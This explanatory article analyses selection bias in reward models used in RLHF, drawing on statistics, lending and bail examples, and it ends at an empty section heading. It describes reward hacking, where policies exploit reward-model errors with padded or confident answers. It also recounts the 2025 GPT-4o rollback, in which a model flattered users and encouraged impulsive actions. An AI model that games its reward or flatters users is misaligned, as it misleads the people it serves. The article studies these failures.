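# Selection bias in reward models trained on earlier policies' outputs

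## What is a reward model, and whose outputs does it learn from?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models use reward models in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses that a language model has written, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and it remains a standard part of training chat assistants to be polite and useful.

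A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses written by one version of the language model. Training then changes the language model, which writes different responses, and the reward model goes on scoring them although nobody has labelled anything much like them. These scores can be badly wrong. A statistician would suspect selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a dataset are not a fair sample of the cases to which people apply the results. Econometricians and credit analysts have long had corrections for biases of this kind, which raises the question of which ones would work on a reward model.

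### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from the fact that people can recognise a helpful answer but can't write down a formula for one. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so people can convey their standard with little effort by comparing answers.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. The probability that policy $\pi$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$ is usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

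*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps for training InstructGPT. The team began with GPT-3, which could continue any text but did not reliably do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting policy for the later stages.

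The team then showed contractors between four and nine model responses to each prompt in a second set of 33,000 and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each task gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model was a fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed, so that it output a single number instead of token probabilities. It had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

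A comparison gives only an order, and the reward model has to produce a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

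The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only the difference in rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

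To fit the reward model, developers choose parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the reward model puts the winner one point above the loser, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum before averaging. If it puts the winner one point below, the pair adds 1.31.

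The InstructGPT reward model did well when tested on new labellers. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of new labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. This test doesn't show how well the same reward model would do on responses from a policy that had changed.

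### Training against the score

In the last step, the InstructGPT team trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy then wrote new responses, and the cycle repeated for many rounds.

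Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the new policy writes, and its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm cousin of the bit. In practice the training code deducts $\beta$ times this log ratio from the score of each response. A response that the new policy writes ten times as often as the starting policy did loses $2.3\beta$, and one that it writes a thousand times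 as often loses $6.9\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of novelty. (InstructGPT's main version had a further term that preserved the model's skill at ordinary text prediction, which has no bearing on the reward model.)

The penalty is older than InstructGPT. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took it from earlier work when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives two reasons for using it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. The second reason implies that the team already expected a reward model's scores to be unreliable on responses unlike the labelled ones.

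This is because the two formulas average over different responses. The loss averages over $D$, whose responses came from whichever policy was available at the time of labelling, called the data-generating policy. The training objective averages over responses from $\pi$, the policy being trained. If the labelled responses all came from the starting policy, the two distributions match only at the first update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) bases its analysis on this case, in which the reward model learns from the fine-tuned model's replies and then stays fixed while reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that model.

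In practice, a reward model's training comparisons can come from several sources. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and Reddit users, among other sources. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the labelling and training steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy each time. In their own project, most comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The data then comes from a mixture of sources, and the reward model still has to score outputs from a later policy than any in that mixture.

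Part of the lag comes from how preference data is bought. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with small contracts costing around $500,000 and annotators for subjects such as mathematics and coding booked weeks in advance. Lambert also reports a working assumption among practitioners that the best comparisons use outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, but says there is little published evidence for this.

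### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses stops improving or declines. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained several policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' judgments diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

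This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses that an overoptimized policy has improved at what the reward model measures. It may have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before, or to repeat rare tokens that raise the score. Lambert attributes the problem to a measure that was never quite right, while Ackermann and colleagues argue that the measure becomes inaccurate because the responses no longer resemble those it was fitted on.

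Overoptimization can come from flaws in the labellers' preferences, from the reward model's errors in predicting those preferences, or from both. The two causes call for different remedies. If labellers like confident padding, a reward model that copied them perfectly would still teach the policy to pad, and no correction for selection could help. If the reward model agrees with the labellers on familiar responses and departs from them only on unfamiliar ones, reweighting the old labels or collecting new labels on unfamiliar responses might help. How far overoptimization is a selection problem depends on how much each cause contributes.

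Measuring how optimization against a reward model affects the true quality of responses requires judging that quality throughout training. This is very expensive with human judges, because the effects are small, people disagree, and a curve needs measurements at many points and for many reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the judge and treated its scores as the true quality. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and could measure the gold score of the results at any point,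 at almost no cost.

Most of the controlled evidence on overoptimization depends on a gold model, so the gold model's limits matter. It is itself learned, has the same architecture as the proxies, and presumably makes some of the same errors. The set-up measures how far a proxy drifts from this bigger model, so it cannot detect any fault the two share. The gold model's labels in this experiment were also free of noise, whereas human labellers contradict each other about a quarter of the time. Ackermann and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that a small model imitating a large one resembles the real situation, in which a large model imitates something larger still, human judgement. That seems fair for errors caused by limited capacity, but less obviously so for errors caused by human inconsistency. The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is therefore valuable, because they found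 the same pattern with human judges.

### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

Learned reward models are no longer the only source of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes them from automatic checkers and model judges. An automatic checker is a fixed rule that tests, for instance, whether the final answer to a math problem matches the known one. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. Checkers need no human comparisons, but they are hard to design when a correct answer can take many forms, as a proof can.

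Current systems mix all three. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a large language model for coding and general use, describes right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science and code, and a blend of the three for general conversation. According to the report, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models give steady signals and take little compute, but are more open to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits superficial patterns without getting better at the task. Language models that write out an evaluation resist this better, but their scores are noisier.

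*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the pattern Gao and colleagues found also occurs with model judges. Policies trained against ordinary judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges but, after a while, lower scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict scored much better with the gold-standard judge.

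Some teams still use the older arrangement, sometimes with a larger mismatch between the policy and the reward model's training data than InstructGPT had. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, uses a ready-made public reward model to score responses in its RLHF stage. Its developers left out prompts with complicated instructions and prompts for agentic tasks because the reward model could not assess them reliably. They collected no new human labels, so the reward model's training data included none of the policy's own responses, and the mismatch is present from the first update. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF use a ready-made reward model to avoid the work of collecting preference data.

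Banks have long had a similar problem. A bank that builds a credit score from its own records knows only whether the applicants it accepted, under the lending rule it used at the time, repaid their loans. If it then changes the rule and lends to different people, it relies on the score most for the kinds of applicants it has the least repayment data on.

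## In what sense is the training data selected?

A reward model's comparisons, like a bank's repayment records, include outcomes for only some cases. Statisticians classify missing data by why those particular outcomes are missing, because the reason determines how well the observed cases can represent the others.

### Three ways for a label to be missing

A comparison $v = (x, y_1, y_0)$ consists of a prompt and two responses. Let $c$ be the choice a labeller would make if asked, 1 for $y_1$ and 0 for $y_0$. The pool contains all the comparisons on which the reward model's predictions will matter. For each one, let $S = 1$ if a labeller judged it and $S = 0$ otherwise. Every comparison in the pool has a value of $c$, but the data contain that value only where $S = 1$.

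Labels are missing completely at random if labelling depends on nothing at all about the comparison:

$$P(S=1 \mid v, c) = P(S=1)$$

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of credit scoring, notes that a lender could get such data only by accepting applicants at random.

Labels are missing at random if labelling depends on the comparison's visible features and on nothing else:

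$$P(S=1 \mid v, c) = P(S=1 \mid v)$$

The name is misleading because this kind of selection can be extremely uneven. A company could label 90% of its cooking comparisons and 0.1% of its legal ones, and the condition would still hold as long as the choice a labeller would make did not affect which legal comparisons got labels.

Labels are missing not at random if $P(S=1 \mid v, c) \neq P(S=1 \mid v)$. This usually happens because a hidden factor affects both whether a case gets a label and what the label is.

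The middle definition has two versions. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Donald Rubin's original 1976 definition concerned only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while many later writers require the equality to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) points out that the stricter version is the one that justifies consistency, meaning an estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. Consistency is what matters for a reward model, so the stricter version applies here.

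### The standard case is selection on what the model can see

In the simplest version of RLHF, the data-generating policy draws two responses to each prompt and labellers judge every pair it draws. Suppose half the pool consists of these pairs, all with labels, and the other half consists of pairs that the new policy writes for the same prompts, none with labels. Write $q(v)$ for the probability that a policy produces both responses, which is $\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_0 \mid x)$. The chance that a given comparison has a label is then

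$$P(S=1 \mid v) = \frac{q_{\text{old}}(v)}{q_{\text{old}}(v) + q_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

A pair that the new policy produces 999 times as often as the old one has a label one time in a thousand. This selection is severe, but the formula does not contain $c$. The old policy generated its responses from only the prompt and some random numbers, before any labeller saw them. The reward model reads the same prompt and the full text of both responses, so the labels are missing at random and the selection is on observed features. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and use while the relation between input and label stays the same.

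It is tempting to object that the old policy wrote good answers more often than bad ones, so selection must depend on quality. It does, but only through the text. Once the two responses are fixed, learning that somebody labelled them gives no further clue to which one a labeller would prefer. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$P(c \mid v, S=1) = \frac{P(S=1 \mid v, c)\,P(c \mid v)}{P(S=1 \mid v)} = P(c \mid v)$$

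Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, worked out what this implies for different learning methods. A method that estimates the probability of a label given the features, as logistic regression does, approaches the same answer on a selected sample as on a random one. The Bradley–Terry reward model is a logistic regression with a learned difference in rewards in place of the usual weighted sum of features, so the same result applies.

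Zadrozny showed this with 1,000 artificial data points whose labels followed a logistic curve. A selected sample with far fewer points at the low end gave the same fitted curve. On a public census dataset, Zadrozny then made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. For logistic regression, the gap in error between selected and random samples shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, which wrongly treats the features as independent within each class, did worse as the selected sample grew.

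So a correctly specified reward model with enough data would need no correction for selection, however far the new policy had moved. If a reward model's scores go wrong in the standard case, at least one of the assumptions behind this result must be false.

Zadrozny's artificial labels followed a logistic curve, but a reward model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement everywhere. In that case, where the data lie affects what it learns. Estimates are also noisier where labels are few. If the old policy used some style of answer once in a million responses, 100,000 labelled pairs would contain an expected 0.2 examples of it. Coverage, the probability that the old policy gives to the responses the new policy produces, matters too. Zadrozny's result requires $P(S=1 \mid v)$ to be above zero everywhere. A language model meets this requirement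 in theory because it gives some probability to any string of tokens, but developers often sample with settings that discard unlikely tokens, and then some responses have no chance of being labelled.

### Users who choose whether to rate

Some preference data come from users who choose whether to rate a response, rather than from labellers who judge every pair they are shown. Chat assistants often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can train on the clicks, but very few users click. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between Google developers and an internal coding assistant and found ratings on roughly 200, or 0.6%. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings,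 and about a third of the people who had never given feedback didn't know they could.

The hidden factor here is how the user feels about the response, since a strong reaction both prompts the click and decides which button it lands on. Let $v$ now stand for a single prompt and response, and let $c = 1$ if the user would give a thumbs-up when asked. Bayes' rule gives the distortion in the log odds, which is the scale on which a logistic model learns its scores:

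$$\log\frac{P(c=1 \mid v, S=1)}{P(c=0 \mid v, S=1)} = \log\frac{P(c=1 \mid v)}{P(c=0 \mid v)} + \log\frac{P(S=1 \mid v, c=1)}{P(S=1 \mid v, c=0)}$$

Suppose a response pleases half its users, and displeased users are three times as likely to click. Only a quarter of the clicks will be thumbs-up, and the response's score will be 1.1 too low. If the same ratio held for every response, all the scores would fall by 1.1, which would do no harm because the zero point is arbitrary. The bias does harm when the ratio differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose displeased users are three times as likely as pleased users to click on a blunt answer, but the two groups are equally likely to click on a flattering one. If each answer pleases half its users, the flattering one will score 1.1 higher. A policy trained on those scores would learn to flatter people who like flattery no better than bluntness,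 and collecting more clicks wouldn't correct this.

Little is known about how these ratios vary in practice. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages often contain complaints and rarely praise. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They warn that such data may over-represent problematic conversations, and that the mix may change as models improve, because people will have fewer plain failures to complain about and other kinds of conversation will make up more of what gets rated.

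Clicks that can only be positive are even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers users who copy a response, which they do only if they are satisfied with it and have a reason to copy it. People copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it. On its own, a copying rate of 10% could mean that the response satisfied every user and a tenth of them had a reason to copy it, or that it satisfied a fifth of users and half of those had a reason to copy it.

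### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27 OpenAI could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on April 28 began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

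OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

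In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI named thumbs data as one of several contributors and a likely amplifier. It also blamed users' preferences, but didn't mention which users chose to rate. If users generally prefer agreeable answers, the problem lies in the labels, and collecting ratings from every user would have had the same effect on the model. The published account therefore doesn't establish that the episode was a case of selection bias.

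Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received an above-average share of thumbs-up. Users may like such conversations at the time, or the satisfied ones may be unusually likely to leave a rating. Thumbs data alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the dataset includes only conversations that users rated. OpenAI's pre-launch trials with a small number of users looked good, but they had a related weakness because thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI used to judge them.

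### Skipped pairs, dropped pairs and private knowledge

Paid annotators still choose whether to rate a pair unless they are required to answer. If they can skip pairs, the hidden factor in that choice is their confidence. Consider two answers to a tax question, one of which contains an error that only an accountant would spot. If annotators who don't know tax law skip the pair, the labels come from those who do, which improves the data. But if the wrong answer is fluent enough to make the others confident, they also label the pair and prefer the wrong answer. The reward model is trained on the same text either way, with no record of what the annotator knew. This effect is inferred from how annotation works, and its size is unknown.

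Developers may also discard pairs after labelling, because the annotator called a tie or several annotators disagreed. Selection then depends directly on the labels, and through them on how close people judge the two responses to be, which is the quantity a reward model is supposed to learn. If 20% of annotators prefer the first response, 10% prefer the second and 70% see no difference, discarding the ties makes the first response appear to win two times in three.

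A filter for agreement has an effect that is easy to calculate. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If each annotator prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the true difference in reward, the share of kept pairs in which the first response wins is

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3} = \sigma(3d)$$

The filter triples every reward difference, so a 73% preference becomes a 95% one. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the filter would preserve the order of the responses, but a KL penalty with the same coefficient would be only a third as strong relative to the reward. The filter would also discard roughly four pairs in ten if any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did.

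Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ, without either being wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. If 60% of people like the detail and 40% don't, 77% of unanimous verdicts from three raters will favour it, and a reward model trained only on those verdicts will learn a stronger preference for detail than people have.

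Finally, the rater may know something that the text doesn't contain. A developer who asks for code can run it. If the developer goes back to work when the code runs correctly and returns to click thumbs-down only when it fails, the result determines both whether a label exists and what it is. Kozodoi and colleagues give a similar example from lending, in which staff manually reject an applicant whose score qualifies for approval because they know of a court judgment that the scorecard doesn't include. They add that it is difficult in practice to tell whether data are missing at random, because the hidden factors can't be observed.

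Private knowledge or circumstances can change the label without affecting what gets labelled, which is a separate problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines how a rater's state while rating can push judgements in a consistent direction, and gives the example of a preference that moves from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this shifts the reward difference by 0.12. The reward model would learn the shift as though it were real, and correcting for selection would not remove it, because the bias is in the labels.

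### Selective labels

Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" when past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduces the problem with the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if a judge releases that defendant, so the records depend on the judges' choices. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new decision system with data collected under the system one hopes to improve. A reward model trained on an earlier policy's outputs has a similar problem, because that policy determined which outputs could be labeled.

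Judges also notice things that aren't in the case file, such as a defendant's manner in court. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) represent these as a hidden variable $U$ that affects both the decision and the outcome, so the labels are missing not at random. Correcting for this usually requires extra information, such as random assignment of defendants to stricter and more lenient judges.

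De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, show that selective labels can cause problems even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. Standard corrections assume that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no record of what any such defendant did on bail. The usual correction weights each observed case by one over its probability of being observed, so that it also represents similar unobserved cases. This can't be done when no such cases were observed. A model will still produce predictions for these defendants, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

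De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much this matters with records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome of interest, whether the child was later placed outside the home, is observed only for those. In a partly artificial version of the data, the researchers treated a referral as correctly screened out unless a model of the workers' decisions gave it more than a 90% chance of investigation. A risk model trained on the remaining cases generalised badly to the ones that workers had confidently screened out. The failure showed up only when the test set included those screened-out cases as well as the labelled ones. The accuracy figures that developers report for reward models could miss a similar failure if the held-out comparisons come from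 the same policy as the training data.

Their remedy uses the experts' judgement to fill the gap. Where workers almost always screen out a type of case, the method assumes that they are right and adds those cases to the training data as negatives. This is harder to defend for a language model. A judge who always refuses bail to a certain kind of defendant is making a prediction about that defendant, but an old policy has made no judgement about the responses it never writes. Many of those responses are gibberish, but they also include the better answers that training is meant to find.

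### How this differs from lending

A bank's choice of which loan applicants to accept shapes its future data, but the bank doesn't create the applicants. If its scorecard badly overrates a type of person who makes up one in 10,000 applicants, the mistake applies only to that small share. Some people learn to present themselves well on a form, but the bank isn't training them to do it.

In RLHF the optimizer chooses which responses the reward model must score, and it chooses them by their scores. The KL-penalised objective has a known solution, in which the new policy gives each response a probability proportional to

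$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward model overrates one type of response by 3 points, this type makes up one in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs, and all responses are actually equally good. With $\beta = 0.3$, the optimizer multiplies the odds of the overrated type by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That type then makes up 69% of the new policy's outputs, whereas an error this rare would cost a lender almost nothing.

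Corrections for selection bias borrowed from lending or bail are harder to apply to reward models. A bank can describe the population its scorecard should fit before building the scorecard, because people are already applying for loans. A reward model has to fit the outputs of the policy trained with it, and those outputs depend on the reward model, including its mistakes.

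## Why do reward models err where the old policy rarely went?

When labellers judge every pair that the old policy draws, misspecification and a shortage of labels can make a reward model's scores wrong, but selection alone doesn't. Training a policy to maximise those scores adds a third cause, because it tends to favour responses that the reward model overrates. These causes usually occur together but call for different remedies, and an example with a single feature is enough to tell them apart.

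### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a response has one measurable feature $x$, say how detailed it is compared with the old policy's average, and its true reward is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4}$$

More detail raises the reward up to $x = 2$, where it peaks at 1. The reward then falls as detail increases, returning to 0 at $x = 4$. The old policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 98% of them lie below $x = 2$.

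A developer now fits a straight line to the true rewards of these responses by least squares. The slope is the covariance of $x$ and $r$ divided by the variance of $x$. Since $x^2$ has no covariance with $x$ when $x$ is symmetric around zero, the slope is 1. The line must also match the average reward of the old responses, which is $0 - 1/4$. The fitted reward model is therefore $\hat r(x) = x - 0.25$. (Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons would give a slightly flatter line, which ranks responses in the same order.)

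Training against this line with a KL penalty multiplies the old density by $e^{x/\beta}$, which gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the policy's mean moves to 4 and its average score under the line is 3.75. The average of $x^2$ is now $16 + 1$, so the true average reward is $4 - 17/4 = -0.25$, the same as before training.

| Mean of the policy | KL from the old policy (nats) | Average score | Average true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
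|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.2% |

The last column gives the share of response pairs from each row's policy that the line orders correctly. The line ranks the response with the larger $x$ higher, which is correct only when the two values add up to less than 4. The sum is nearly always below 4 for pairs from the old policy and almost never below 4 for pairs from the policy at 4.

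The average overestimate is half the KL divergence, so it grows steadily, with no threshold at which the line stops being accurate. A penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ would have stopped the policy at a mean of 2, the best available, but a developer who sees only the scores has no reason to choose that penalty.

More labels on old responses wouldn't help, because the developer already has the exact line that an infinite number of them would give. The best-fitting line depends on where the responses lie, and for responses centred on 4 it slopes downwards.

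Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied this situation for statistical models in general. When the model is misspecified and the inputs come from a different distribution than the target population, the best large-sample fit weights each observation by the ratio of the two densities. Ordinary fitting weights all observations equally, so it finds the best parameters for the distribution the inputs came from rather than for the target population.

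Ackermann and colleagues apply the argument to RLHF. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the old policy's comparisons, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's comparisons. By definition, $\theta^\circ$ can't do better than $\theta^*$ on the current policy's comparisons. Training on unlimited labels from the old policy leads to $\theta^\circ$, so every later update follows the gradient of a reward that isn't the best available for the current policy's responses. They conclude that standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

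That conclusion depends on the assumption that the reward model is misspecified, since otherwise a single parameter setting would minimise both losses. Ackermann and colleagues state this assumption and illustrate it with a two-dimensional example that is misspecified by design, because the network has only four hidden units, far too few to fit the wavy reward surface. The network was accurate around the starting policy but quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose early and then fell.

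It's harder to argue that a reward model with billions of parameters is misspecified, because it can represent an enormous range of functions of text. There are still reasons to expect some misspecification. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one number, and when people's tastes differ, their pooled choices generally don't fit any set of single numbers. Also, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), developers have usually trained reward models for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. A large network trained this briefly may behave more like a simple model than its parameter count suggests. It's an open question how much of the error in real reward models comes from misspecification.

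### Few labels in the tail

Now give the developer a model with the right shape, $a + bx + cx^2$, and labels that contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fit is no longer biased, but it is uncertain. With $n$ labels from the old policy, the variance of the predicted reward at $x$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + x^2 + \frac{(x^2-1)^2}{2}\right)$$

The bracket equals 1.5 at $x = 0$, the middle of the old distribution, and 129.5 at $x = 4$. With 100 labels, the typical error is 0.12 at $x = 0$ and 1.1 at $x = 4$, which is more than the height of the peak. With 10,000 labels, the error at $x = 4$ drops to 0.11. The straight line's error at $x = 4$ is 3.75 however many labels the developer buys.

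The quadratic achieves this even though only about two of 10,000 old responses would fall between 3.5 and 4.5. It extrapolates the reward there from responses near the middle, which is safe only because it has the right shape. A neural network isn't guaranteed to have the right shape, so its score at $x = 4$ depends on those two noisy labels and on its architecture, pretraining and initial weights.

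So a rigid model can extrapolate with great confidence in the wrong direction, while a flexible one has almost no data to constrain it in that region. More labels from the old policy help a flexible model, but very slowly. Ten times as many labels would include about 20 near $x = 4$, but even a billion would include only about one beyond $x = 6$.

### Why the policy finds overrated responses

The errors need not be positive. If the true reward were $x + x^2/4$, the best line would be $x + 0.25$, which would underrate the policy at 4 by four points, so training would turn out better than the scores indicated. Many features of text probably do resemble the original example, since detail, politeness and caution help only up to a point, but that is a guess about text and doesn't follow from the statistics.

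The optimizer's curse is a more general reason for errors to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is likely to be too high. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average.

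The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because true value then has more influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler first calculated an average disappointment of 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. The effect also grows with the number of options. For equally good options, it is about 2.0 standard deviations with 30 options and 3.2 with 1,000, and reinforcement learning compares far more responses than that.

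The curse can occur even when the new policy gives the same kinds of responses as the old one. If the reward model's errors on the old policy's responses are independent of quality and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then its average error on the KL-penalised solution's responses is $s^2/\beta$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the reward model overrates the new policy's responses by one point on average.

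In this case, though, the true reward still rises, because the same process also favours responses that really are better. Similarly, an analyst whose estimates are all equally reliable should still pick the option with the highest estimate, but expect it to fall short of that estimate. The curse alone therefore explains a gap between score and quality, but not why quality falls in the table above once the policy passes 2.

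The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 1,000 familiar responses have scoring errors of about 0.1, ten unfamiliar ones have errors of about 1, and all are equally good. The best familiar score will be about 0.3 too high and the best unfamiliar score about 1.5 too high, so an unfamiliar response will rank first about 99 times in 100. Scores are noisiest where labels are few, so a search for the highest score tends to pick unfamiliar responses that were overrated by chance. If the unfamiliar responses are slightly worse on average, the search will also make the policy worse.

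### What the coverage bounds guarantee

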